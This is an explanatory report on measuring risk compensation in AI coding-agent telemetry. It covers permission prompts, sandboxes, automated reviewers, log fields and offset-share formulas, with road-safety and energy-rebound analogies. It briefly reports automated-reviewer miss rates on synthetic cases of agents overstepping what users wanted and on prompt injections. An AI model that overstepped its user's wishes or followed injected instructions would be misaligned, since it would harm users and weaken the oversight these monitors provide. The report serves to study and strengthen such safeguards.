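# Detecting risk compensation in AI agent deployment telemetry

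## Agent safeguards, risk compensation and what logs record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling other services, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies that sell agents add safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent or limit harm from those actions. Users may then behave in riskier ways because a safeguard has lowered the risk they perceive, which researchers call risk compensation. For example, someone who knows that the agent can access only one folder may give it a riskier task or stop reading what it does. Risk compensation offsets part of the safeguard's protection, and could in principle offset all of it.

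Agents also keep detailed records of their own use, called telemetry. Whether an analyst can detect and measure risk compensation in these records depends first on what they contain.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test and delete some old build files. The program sends the request to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured instruction such as "read this file" or "run this command". The program executes the call and sends the output back to the model, which then chooses its next call. File reads run without interruption. Before an edit to the test or a deletion of the build files, the program stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve or reject the action. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), this is the default for almost anything that changes a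 file or runs a command, except for a few harmless commands. Once the developer approves, the tool runs, and the loop continues until the model has no more calls to make.

An organisation can set up Claude Code to send a record of each step to the organisation's servers. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists these records, a few of which are relevant to studying risk-taking.

| Step in the session | Record | What it holds |
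|---|---|---|
| The user submits a request | user_prompt | Time and length; the text only if the organisation switches that on |
| The program calls the model | api_request | Model, token counts, estimated cost, duration |
| A person or a setting rules on the tool call | tool_decision | Accept or reject, and the source of the decision |
| The program waits for the user's answer | A timed "blocked on user" entry | Length of the wait; needs an optional tracing feature |
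| The tool finishes | tool_result | Tool name, success or failure, duration, source of the permission |

The most useful field here is the source of the decision. Its labels distinguish between a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs at that point) and several kinds of answer from the user, permanent or temporary, so an analyst can tell whether a person approved an action on the spot or a standing rule allowed it. Anthropic uses the same labels in Cowork, another of its agents.

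By default, Claude Code logs that the agent ran a shell command but not which one, so listing a folder and deleting it look the same. An administrator has to switch on the logging of tool details before anyone can properly count irreversible actions, meaning those whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. Claude Code also writes tool_result only for calls that ran, so an analyst who uses that record alone will miss every call that a user rejected. It logs user_prompt for turns that the program starts on its own as well as for those a person typed.

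Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, logs much the same events. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the record that opens each conversation also usefully includes the sandbox and approval settings in force. Codex exports nothing until someone turns telemetry on, and Claude Code's export is optional too. Anthropic collects its own operational telemetry separately. An outside researcher will usually have either the data one organisation chose to collect or the data a vendor chose to publish.

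### What the safeguards do

The effectiveness of a permission prompt depends on how closely users read it. Anthropic warned in 2025 that constantly clicking "approve" can lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop looking closely at what they approve.

A sandbox relies on the operating system instead. By default, Codex can write only inside the current project folder and has no network access. It works within those limits without asking, and a separate approval policy sets when it must ask to go beyond them. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use, but gives no sample size or method. The sandbox causes this drop by design, whatever users do, so the drop is not evidence that users had grown more trusting.

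An automated reviewer is a classifier or second model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In Codex, it reviews only requests that would otherwise have needed approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a process with more steps for the company's coding agent. Calls on a pre-approved list run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and the rest go to a classifier, which Cursor acknowledges can wrongly allow or block calls. This process became Cursor's recommended default on May 29, 2026, a week after the company closed its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users.

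Checkpoints and spending caps limit the damage from a mistake. A checkpoint is a saved state the user can return to, which restores files but cannot unsend an email. A spending cap limits how much the agent can spend. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an example of how little a cap can help. An agent with permission to pay a holding deposit on a flat, up to a limit, pays it. The letting agency's agent then demands far too much personal data, and a security monitor correctly halts the application. The user loses the deposit even though every control worked.

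### The road-safety evidence

The classic claim about risk compensation concerns cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government mandated seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels in the mid to late 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman (1975), in *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, objected that those studies ignored both the safety people would have bought without any rule and drivers' responses to the devices. He concluded that these responses offset virtually all of the safety gain. His data implied that the rules saved some car occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

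Much of the argument rests on pedestrian deaths, because seat belts do not protect pedestrians. If belts cause more of these deaths, they must do so by changing how people drive. An agent study can apply the same reasoning to actions that a safeguard does not cover, such as outgoing emails after the launch of a sandbox that protects only local files.

Other economists soon disputed the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offsetting behaviour in time-series data, but the direct engineering benefit appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on a richer data set and found little or no offset.

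A trial with Munich taxis gave a cleaner comparison. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, and one forecast was that universal ABS would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15 percent. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS. They collected accident data for 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to later accounts, drivers with ABS crashed as often as the others or somewhat more often, and the mix of crash types differed. The researchers identified six mechanisms of compensation, including drivers paying less attention because they felt safer.

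Equal crash rates alone would not have established risk compensation, because a safeguard can fail to reduce crashes for reasons unrelated to drivers' caution. The British laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women in ABS cars, and suspected that something about the system kept many drivers from benefiting from it even when they understood it. The US road-safety agency NHTSA compared the speeds of passing cars, using number plates to identify those with ABS, and found no significant difference, though the ABS cars averaged slightly faster at each site. The Munich data on how people drove are therefore as important as the crash counts.

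By contrast, Cohen and Einav (2003) found no significant evidence of risk compensation in their study of US seat belt laws, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They used annual data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. States passed belt laws in different years, so Cohen and Einav could compare them while allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They estimated separately how the laws affected belt use and how belt use affected deaths. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that allowed a fine only after a stop for something else raised it by about 11. Each additional percentage point of use saved an estimated 136 lives. They based their finding on compensation on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists,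 which did not change significantly.

Cohen and Einav also explain why some earlier studies had found risk compensation. People are more likely to buckle up when a crash is more likely, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. They estimate that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the federal government's figure of 5,536, yet they found no clear sign of riskier driving. A shortfall against a forecast may simply mean that the forecast was too high.

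Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among car occupants, and most estimates of the change in deaths outside the car were indistinguishable from zero. But in three of the four estimates that gave populous states more weight, upgrading from a weak law to a strict one was associated with more deaths outside the car, which is what risk compensation would produce.

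So compensation can happen, and its size seems to vary widely with the safeguard. Perhaps drivers respond more to brakes, which they feel at every hard stop, than to a belt that matters only in a crash. If so, an agent safeguard that users notice at every action may be more likely to cause compensation than one they rarely notice. But that is a guess, and none of these studies gives a figure for cars that can be applied to agents.

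### Counterfactuals, confounds and chance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives its developers a sandbox on June 1. In May, 10 percent of them delegated at least one irreversible action to the agent, and in June, 14 percent did. The sandbox may not explain the whole increase. To measure its effect, the company would need to know the counterfactual, which is what the same developers would have done in June without the sandbox, and logs can't record that. If a better model came out on June 3, developers might have delegated bolder tasks anyway. The model would then be a confound, a factor other than the safeguard that changes the measure and whose effect an analyst can mistake for the safeguard's.

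A change in what a log records can look like a change in behavior. Claude Code used to attach the name of an outside tool server to every model request that followed a call to that server. Since version 2.1.222, it attaches the name only to requests that used the result, and Anthropic warns that dashboards built on this field will show a drop after the upgrade. A company that introduced a safeguard in the same week as the upgrade could easily mistake the drop for a sign that its developers had become warier of outside tools.

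Assigning the sandbox at random deals with confounds. Suppose a random half of the company's 2,000 developers receive it. The new model and the changed log affect both halves alike, so the half without the sandbox can serve as the counterfactual. Both halves start at 10 percent, and in June the figure is 14 percent with the sandbox and 12 percent without it. The sandbox's estimated effect is two points, since the other two points of the increase would have occurred without it.

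Chance could still explain the difference, because a different draw would have put different developers in each half. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate that accounts for this. If the company repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true effect. Here the range is about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no effect and with an effect more than twice the estimate. With 10,000 developers in each half and the same percentages, the range would be about 1 to 3 points, and the company could be fairly confident that the sandbox had changed something.

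Logs would still not show why developers delegated more to the agent after it was sandboxed. They may have felt safer, or the sandbox may have made the agent faster to use, so that they delegated more of everything. Only the first is risk compensation, and logs don't record what developers felt.

### The evidence on agents

Bhatia and Neuman give reasons to expect risk compensation with agents, but they do not measure it. If a system can release a held payment and retry a failed application in the background, a mistake does almost no harm. Requests for confirmation also wear out users' attention. Developers therefore have a reason to let the agent act on a weaker guess about what the user wants and rely on automatic recovery to fix mistakes. They get a smoother product, while someone else deals with the constant failures.

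The paper presents this as an architectural hypothesis. It notes that risk compensation is still disputed in its original field and that the effect "has not been measured" in multi-agent systems. Its argument is also mostly about developers who relax an agent's checks. Whether users delegate riskier tasks or supervise less once a safeguard is in place is a separate question. Anthropic's announcement of its sandbox reports the fall in permission prompts but gives no figure for what people delegated afterwards.

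## Defining the offset as a quantity

The offset share measures how much of a safeguard's protection users cancel by taking more risk. To calculate it, an analyst predicts how much harm would remain if the safeguard worked as expected and nobody changed their behaviour, then compares that prediction with the harm that actually occurs. Both depend on expected harm, the average loss that a given amount of agent use would cause.

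### Expected harm

Sort the agent's actions into task classes, such as reversible edits and irreversible actions. For each class, multiply five quantities, then add up the results:

Expected harm = Σ (N × p × m × s × L)

- N is the number of actions in the class.
- p is the chance that an action is harmful.
- m is the chance that the person misses a harmful action.
- s is the chance that the safeguard misses it.
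- L is the average loss when a harmful action goes through.

Without a safeguard, s is 1, and if nobody reviews an action, m is 1. Users who delegate more irreversible actions raise N, and users who read less carefully raise m. Users can also raise p and L within a class, for example by letting the agent delete records from a live database instead of a test copy.

Leaving out L can make a partial offset look complete. In the Munich taxi trial, anti-lock brakes probably still reduced harm, though by less than engineers expected. Drivers with the brakes crashed about as often as the others, but according to Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the crashes that their behaviour seemed to add were less severe than those the brakes prevented.

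Multiplying m by s assumes the two misses are independent, meaning the safeguard is no more likely to miss an action when the person has missed it. This can easily be false, since a command that looks harmless to a person may also look harmless to a classifier. In that case, s has to be the safeguard's miss rate among the harmful actions that people miss, which is higher than its overall miss rate.

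Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that lets us check the assumption. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937. The reviewer alone caught 800, the testers alone caught 6, and both missed 110. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100, so multiplying the two miss rates would have understated the joint misses by about 9 percent. That error is small, but subtler commands might get past both more often.

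The error could be much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 8 harmful actions. People miss 80 percent of them, and the safeguard misses 25 percent. If the misses are independent, 1.6 actions get through on average. If the safeguard misses only actions that people also miss, 2 get through, and if the misses overlap as little as possible, 0.4 get through. Narrower task classes help, because some of the dependence comes from mixing obvious commands with subtle ones.

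### The offset share

The offset share is the fraction of the predicted harm reduction that users' changed behaviour takes back:

Offset share = (actual harm − predicted harm) ÷ (harm before − predicted harm)

The offset is a fraction. Its denominator is the harm that the safeguard should have prevented, and its numerator is the part of that harm that occurred anyway. "Harm before" is a proxy for the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard.

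Science Serving Society uses an equivalent formula for traffic, in which the actual safety change equals (1 + f) times the expected change. The offset share is −f, so the chapter's traffic cases can illustrate each range of its values.

| Offset share | Meaning | Traffic case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Less harm than predicted | The 1974 US speed limit of 55 mph, if it also made drivers safer on roads it did not cover (uncertain) |
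| 0 | Exactly the predicted harm | Protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
| Between 0 and 1 | Users take back part of the gain | Swedish drivers with studded tyres, who took a bend faster but kept a larger margin against skidding |
| Above 1 | More harm than before | Painted pedestrian crossings, where drivers hit more pedestrians than at unpainted ones |

A share of exactly 1 means that the safeguard achieved nothing overall, which is roughly what Peltzman claimed for car safety rules.

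In an invented example, 800 of every 100,000 agent actions are irreversible, and 1 percent of those are harmful. People miss 80 percent of the harmful ones. The company then adds a safeguard that misses 25 percent of the harmful actions, and people can still review every action. Every harm causes the same loss, so counting harms is enough.

| | Irreversible actions | Harmful | Missed by people | Missed by safeguard | Harms |
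|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 1% | 80% | 100% (none in place) | 6.4 |
| Predicted | 800 | 1% | 80% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Actual | 1,200 | 1% | 95% | 25% | 2.85 |

The safeguard should have prevented 4.8 harms, but 1.25 of them occurred anyway, so the offset share is 1.25 ÷ 4.8, or 26 percent. Harm still fell by 55 percent, compared with a predicted 75 percent. The example assumes the safeguard caused the rise from 800 to 1,200, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't establish.

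Changing one input at a time shows where the extra 1.25 harms came from. If irreversible actions rise to 1,200 and people still miss 80 percent, 2.4 harms occur, so the change in task mix accounts for 0.80 of the increase. If irreversible actions stay at 800 and people miss 95 percent, 1.9 harms occur, so reduced vigilance accounts for 0.30. The remaining 0.15 comes from the two changes together, because the 400 additional irreversible actions also get the poorer review. An analyst should report it separately.

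The same behaviour offsets more of the benefit when the safeguard is weaker. If the safeguard misses 75 percent of harmful actions instead of 25, the prediction is 4.8 harms, but the same 1,200 actions and 95 percent miss rate in user review produce 8.55. This is worse than having no safeguard, and the offset share is 234 percent. Each extra risky action also has to get past the safeguard to cause harm, so a strong safeguard limits the damage from the risk-taking it encourages. To cancel the whole benefit, users in the first example would have to let four times as many harmful actions past their own review. With the weaker safeguard, an increase of a third would be enough.

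### Harm per action and total harm

The example so far measures harm per 100,000 actions. A safeguard can also lead people to use the agent more, and then total harm can rise even as each action becomes safer. If usage in the example doubles to 200,000 actions, total harm is 5.7, and the offset share for total harm is 85 percent instead of 26 percent. Beyond about 225,000 actions, total harm exceeds its original level.

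The two measures can differ widely, as they did at the painted crossings. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones, a ratio of almost six to one. But more people used the painted crossings, so the risk per pedestrian was only about twice as high.

Agent usage could realistically grow. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of the automated reviewer submit about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Those users had chosen the feature and may have been more active anyway. Extra use adds to total harm whether or not it is risk compensation, so a study should report both total harm and harm per action. Harm per action can also be misleading, because it may fall only because the agent makes more harmless calls, such as additional file reads.

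### Mechanical and behavioural change

In the worked example, people still had the same opportunity to review each action but used it less well. An automated reviewer removes most of that opportunity. The safeguard causes this mechanical change by design, so the prediction has to include it.

Suppose the safeguard in the example is an automated reviewer that completely replaces human review. No human catches harmful actions any more, so m becomes 1 and the correct prediction is 800 × 1% × 25%, or 2 harms. An analyst who leaves m at 80 percent will predict 1.6. If users don't change what they delegate, 2 harms occur and the analyst reports an offset share of 8 percent, even though there was no risk compensation.

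*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than in manual mode. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 would have needed a person's approval, but only 3 led to a question for the user with the reviewer switched on.

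How much protection users lose depends on how good the human review was. In Anthropic's tester study, the reviewer alone would have let through 116 dangerous commands, compared with 110 if the testers had also checked them. The loss is small, but the testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something at stake might catch more.

The analyst also has to know which users were reviewing actions themselves before they switched to the automated reviewer. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Users who switch from that mode gain a check without losing one. If the analyst assumed that every user lost a human check, the prediction would be too pessimistic and could hide real risk compensation.

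Changes in the decisions people still make themselves count as behavioural change. With an automated reviewer, these decisions include which tasks to delegate, what access to grant and whether to inspect the finished work.

### The rebound effect in energy use

Energy economists have worked with the same kind of quantity for decades. When a car uses less fuel per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper and people may drive more. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) gives the example of a 10 percent improvement in fuel efficiency that cuts fuel use by only 9 percent, because extra driving cancels a tenth of the expected saving. Economists usually express this rebound effect as a percentage of the expected saving, and call it "backfire" when it exceeds 100 percent.

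IRGC's *The Rebound Effect* (2013), a literature review, found direct rebound estimates of 0 to 60 percent for homes and 4 to 87 percent for transport, with very little evidence of backfire from household efficiency investments in developed countries. These figures can't be used as estimates for agents, where the incentive is lower perceived risk rather than a lower price. London Economics' *Comfort Taking Evidence Review* (2024) counts a warmer home as a good outcome for people who could not previously heat theirs properly. Riskier delegation can likewise bring benefits that the offset share does not count.

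As with the seat belt forecasts, energy savings can fall short without people changing their behaviour, and energy researchers have measured the other causes. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, reviewed 15 studies of home heating and warned that several had attributed the whole shortfall to behaviour. Savings generally fell short of engineering estimates by 10 to 50 percent. Homes did get warmer in most of the studies, typically by 0.4 to 0.8°C, but the physical characteristics of the house explained about half of that increase. A well-insulated house cools more slowly, so it stays warmer on average even if nobody touches the thermostat, which is a mechanical change in the sense used here. Poor installation and inaccurate engineering models also contributed to the shortfall.

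*Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) estimates the contribution of each of these causes in more than 9,800 homes, all in an Illinois programme that insulates and repairs the homes of low-income families. The average home achieved about 51 percent of the projected savings. Errors in the engineering model explained up to 41 percent of the gap, differences in workmanship up to 43 percent, and the rebound effect at most 6 percent. An analyst who attributed the whole gap to behaviour would have reported a rebound of about 49 percent of the projected savings, when the true figure was at most about 3 percent.

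*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) came to a similar conclusion about the US programme that includes the Illinois scheme. Projected savings were about 2.5 times the actual savings, but the treated homes were not significantly warmer. The researchers could check this because they looked at indoor temperature as well as energy use.

For agents, the least reliable part of the prediction is likely to be the safeguard's miss rate. This rate often comes from the vendor's own tests and depends heavily on what the vendor tested. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer missed 9.7 percent of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted, but only 0.7 percent of synthetic prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic's reviewer missed 7 percent of a set of synthetic attacks, and the company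 warns against treating that as the miss rate in real use.

The safeguard in the invented example might miss 35 percent of harmful actions in practice instead of the 25 percent in the vendor's test. If users change nothing, 2.24 harms would then occur instead of the predicted 1.6, which looks like an offset share of 13 percent. An analyst who had also measured behaviour would see that users still delegated 800 irreversible actions and still missed 80 percent of the harmful ones, so the prediction must be wrong.

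A study that measures behaviour still needs an accurate estimate of the safeguard's miss rate. If irreversible actions rise to 1,200 and people miss 95 percent, the offset share is 26 percent when the safeguard misses 25 percent, but 42 percent when it misses 35 percent. Unless the miss rate comes from real use, the study should calculate the offset share for a range of plausible miss rates.

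## Four measures of user behaviour from agent logs

Users directly affect two quantities in the expected-harm formula: how many actions of each kind the agent takes, and how many harmful actions people miss. In the logs, the irreversibility mix shows what users delegate, while the auto-approve rate, review time per action and permission grants show how closely they supervise it. A safeguard can change any of these four measures by design, so a change in one is not by itself evidence of risk compensation.

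Analysts should usually calculate each measure per user and then average across users, because a pooled figure gives the most weight to the heaviest users. Suppose one user runs 9,000 actions a month, of which 0.5 percent are irreversible, and another runs 1,000, of which 3 percent are. The pooled share of irreversible actions is 0.75 percent. If the first user doubles their usage, the pooled share falls to 0.63 percent, although both users still delegate the same mix of actions.

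### The irreversibility mix

The irreversibility mix is the number of irreversible actions divided by the total number of actions. An analyst can also calculate it by task, as the share of requests that call for at least one irreversible action. If the mix rises after a safeguard launches, users may be trusting the agent with riskier work, or the agent may now be able to finish jobs it used to leave to the user, such as sending an email it has drafted. A fall may mean only that the agent is making more harmless calls, which lower this share just as they lower harm per action.

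Suppose a user asks the agent to move a customer database to a new server, and the agent makes 60 tool calls, 2 of them irreversible. The mix is 3 percent irreversible when counted by action and 100 percent when counted by task. The task label is closer to the user's decision and doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes. But requests are often vague, and "clean up the old builds" might not lead to a permanent deletion. The action label records what the agent tried to do, which the harm formula requires, but it combines the user's choices with the agent's.

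An automated reviewer that blocks deletions also reduces the number the agent carries out, even when users ask for just as many. A study of users should therefore count the tasks they request, or at least the actions the agent attempts, not only the actions that run.

In Claude Code, the tool_decision event covers attempted tool calls, including rejected ones. The analyst needs the optional tool details to grade actions and the text of users' requests to label tasks. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the request text as a separate setting. The prompt.id field links each tool call to the request that led to it. For Codex, the blog post *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) describes a codex.tool_decision event with the decision, its source and the tool's name, but a name such as "shell_exec" doesn't give enough information to grade the action.

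Even the full command may not reveal a deletion. If the agent writes a clean-up script and then runs it, the record of the call that runs the script may contain little more than its file name. The script's text is in the record of the earlier call that wrote it, but Anthropic cuts each input in these records at 512 characters, so a deletion command after that point would be missing.

The safeguard may also change which actions count as irreversible. Once a product saves checkpoints, users can undo file deletions that used to be permanent. If the labels reflect this, the share of actions labelled irreversible falls on launch day even if users behave the same way. It is safer to label every action as if the safeguard did not exist and account for its protection elsewhere in the harm formula, as a lower miss rate or a smaller loss.

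### Grading actions with a model

A million actions are too many for people to label by hand, so analysts use a language model. The model receives a tool call, some of the surrounding conversation and a written definition, and returns a label. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied this method to 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the public API that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. The labelling model was Anthropic's own Claude, which received each call with its system prompt and conversation history.

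Claude classified 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. It classified 80 percent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73 percent as having some human involvement. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, but Anthropic considers these scores useful mainly for comparing actions with one another.

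Privacy constraints prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying API data by hand, so they validated the labels against internal data where possible. In these checks, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled no human as involved, but it sometimes labelled a human as involved when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. Claude could also have missed safeguards that did not appear in the conversation. It could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security tests.

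The sample also gives more weight to long jobs, because Anthropic drew individual calls and could not reliably link them into sessions. The 0.8 percent is a share of actions and could be very different from the share of tasks. It is a single reading from late 2025 and early 2026, so it cannot show how a new safeguard changes the mix of actions.

### How grading errors distort the mix

Irreversible actions are so rare that even a small error rate on reversible actions can produce enough false flags to obscure them. Suppose the true share of irreversible actions is 0.8 percent, and the grader recognises 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of reversible actions (its false-positive rate). These error rates are invented.

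Measured share = (0.8% × 90%) + (99.2% × 0.5%) = 1.22%

Out of 100,000 actions, the grader correctly flags 720 of the 800 irreversible ones and wrongly flags 496 of the other 99,200, so about 41 percent of its flags are false. Anthropic's grader measured 0.8 percent. If it had the same error rates, the true share of irreversible actions would be 0.34 percent.

A larger sample would not solve this. With 998,481 independent calls, chance would move a share of 0.8 percent by only about 0.02 percentage points in either direction, far less than the grading error in the example. An analyst who knows the two error rates can instead correct for them:

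True share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This recovers the 0.8 percent, but it requires a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose people check 1,000 reversible actions by hand and find that the grader wrongly flagged 5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false-positive rate is then about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. As the rate rises across that range, the corrected share falls from about 1.2 percent to almost zero.

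If the error rates stay constant, a study can still detect a change, but the change will look smaller than it is. When the true share rises by 50 percent, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, the measured share rises by 29 percent, from 1.22 to 1.57 percent.

If the grading model is replaced mid-study, the error rates no longer stay constant. Suppose the new model is just as sensitive but wrongly flags 1 percent of reversible actions instead of 0.5 percent. The measured share rises from 1.22 to 1.71 percent, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. An analyst who applies the old correction will conclude that the true share rose from 0.8 to 1.35 percent. If the switch happens around the time a safeguard launches, the result will look like strong risk compensation.

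The simplest protection is to use the same grading model and instructions for the whole study. If the provider withdraws the model, the analyst can regrade the whole period with its replacement, if the organisation has kept the logs. Otherwise, both models should grade the same sample of older actions so the analyst can estimate how much of the jump comes from the switch.

The safeguard may also affect the grader. A grader model may rate the same deletion as less serious if the conversation shows that the agent is working in a sandbox. Analysts can test for this by hand-checking labels from before and after the launch separately.

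### The auto-approve rate

The auto-approve rate is the share of actions, or of sessions, that run without a person approving each action. A rate based on actions should count only those that need approval under the default settings. Claude Code usually reads files without asking, so including those reads would give even careful users a high rate.

The snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues shows how much the auto-approve rate depends on its denominator. Of the 720 actions that would have needed a person's approval, the automated reviewer let 713 run. If the user approved every request in manual mode, the move to the reviewer raised the auto-approve rate from 92.8 to 99.93 percent of all actions, but from 0 to 99 percent of the actions that needed approval. The reviewer caused this whole rise by design.

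In Claude Code, an analyst can start with tool_decision events in which the decision is "accept" and the source is "config" or "hook". The "config" source covers allow-rules in a settings file, the permission mode, the automated reviewer, tools that are inherently safe, and permission that the user gave earlier in the session. Since version 2.1.301, two more fields help to separate these cases. One gives the permission mode at the time of the call, and the other, classifier_verdict, gives the automated reviewer's ruling, but neither identifies the rule that allowed a call.

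The labels also depend on whether the session is interactive. In an interactive terminal session, "user_permanent" marks only the user's choice not to be asked again, and later calls under the same rule appear as "config". In non-interactive sessions, those later calls also appear as "user_permanent". An analyst who pools the two kinds of session will count some automatic approvals as human ones. A team that moves more of its work into non-interactive scripts could therefore appear to supervise more closely.

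A session-based rate needs a rule for sessions in which the mode changes. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, but users can switch modes partway through. Claude Code logs each switch in a permission_mode_changed event, with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger. Codex logs the initial approval settings in the first record of each conversation.

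A rising auto-approve rate may mean that users feel safer, that they are tired of prompts or that the vendor has changed a setting. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A jump in the following weeks would mainly reflect Anthropic's decision. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, but they are not a fair comparison group because they had already shown a strong preference.

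Harder work can also raise the rate. In the February study, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If a safeguard encourages people to delegate longer jobs, they may supervise a smaller share of steps without becoming more careless about any particular kind of job.

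### Approval rates and interruptions

The auto-approve rate differs from the approval rate, which is the share of permission prompts that users approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company sees this as a sign that many people approve commands reflexively.

The figures alone do not establish that. If 97 percent of requests are harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 percent. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual commands. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands gives more direct evidence that reviewers miss them.

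Approval rates also change when a safeguard removes prompts. Suppose users reject 3 of every 100 prompts, and a sandbox then removes 84 of the prompts they would have approved. The remaining 16 still include the 3 they reject, so the rejection rate rises from 3 to 19 percent. Users are no more careful than before, because they make the same decisions about those 16 requests.

Users who no longer approve each action can still interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic found that experienced users let more sessions run without approvals but also interrupt a larger share of the agent's turns. An analyst who looked only at approvals would conclude that these users had stopped supervising. A study should report rejections and interruptions together, because a user who would once have rejected a request at a prompt may now interrupt the agent instead.

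Interruptions can increase without users paying closer attention to safety. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Longer turns also give users more time to interrupt. If the typical turn doubles in length and users interrupt at the same rate per minute, interruptions per turn will nearly double, so interruptions per hour of agent work are worth reporting too.

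The tool_decision event uses the label "user_abort" for prompts that users dismiss without answering. Users can also stop the agent when no prompt is open, so a count of stops based only on that label will be too low.

Some supervision leaves even less trace in permission logs. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a task, 52 percent check the result at the end, and 50 percent set limits in advance. Someone who moves from approving each step to checking the finished work may catch just as many coding errors, but will be too late to stop an irreversible action.

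### Review time per action

Review time is how long a user takes to decide after a permission prompt appears. It is measured for each prompt, and the denominator includes only prompts that a person answered. Claude Code can record this wait as a timed entry called claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user, but Anthropic still describes the underlying tracing feature as a beta.

A fall in review time after a safeguard's launch may mean that users read less carefully, or that they have learned to recognise routine commands quickly. Long waits are even harder to interpret, because the timer keeps running while the user is away. Claude Code has a separate counter for active time, which excludes idle periods and distinguishes keyboard use from the agent's own work. However, it does not link that time to particular prompts, so it can't be used to measure how long someone spent reading any one of them.

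Parallel sessions cause a similar problem. If a developer runs four agents at once, a prompt in one session may go unanswered while the developer works in another. Total waiting time then rises with the number of sessions, even if the developer spends the same few seconds reading each prompt. Analysts can match records by user and time to find waits that overlap with activity in another session, and report those separately.

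A few long waits can dominate an average. In an invented set of ten prompts, nine take between 2 and 6 seconds and the tenth takes half an hour:

2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 1,800

The mean wait is 183 seconds and the median is 3.5 seconds. The median describes the typical prompt far better. The share of prompts that users approve within a short time, such as two seconds, is also useful because long absences barely affect it. If analysts discard waits above some limit, they should choose the limit before seeing the results, since a limit chosen afterwards could create or remove an effect.

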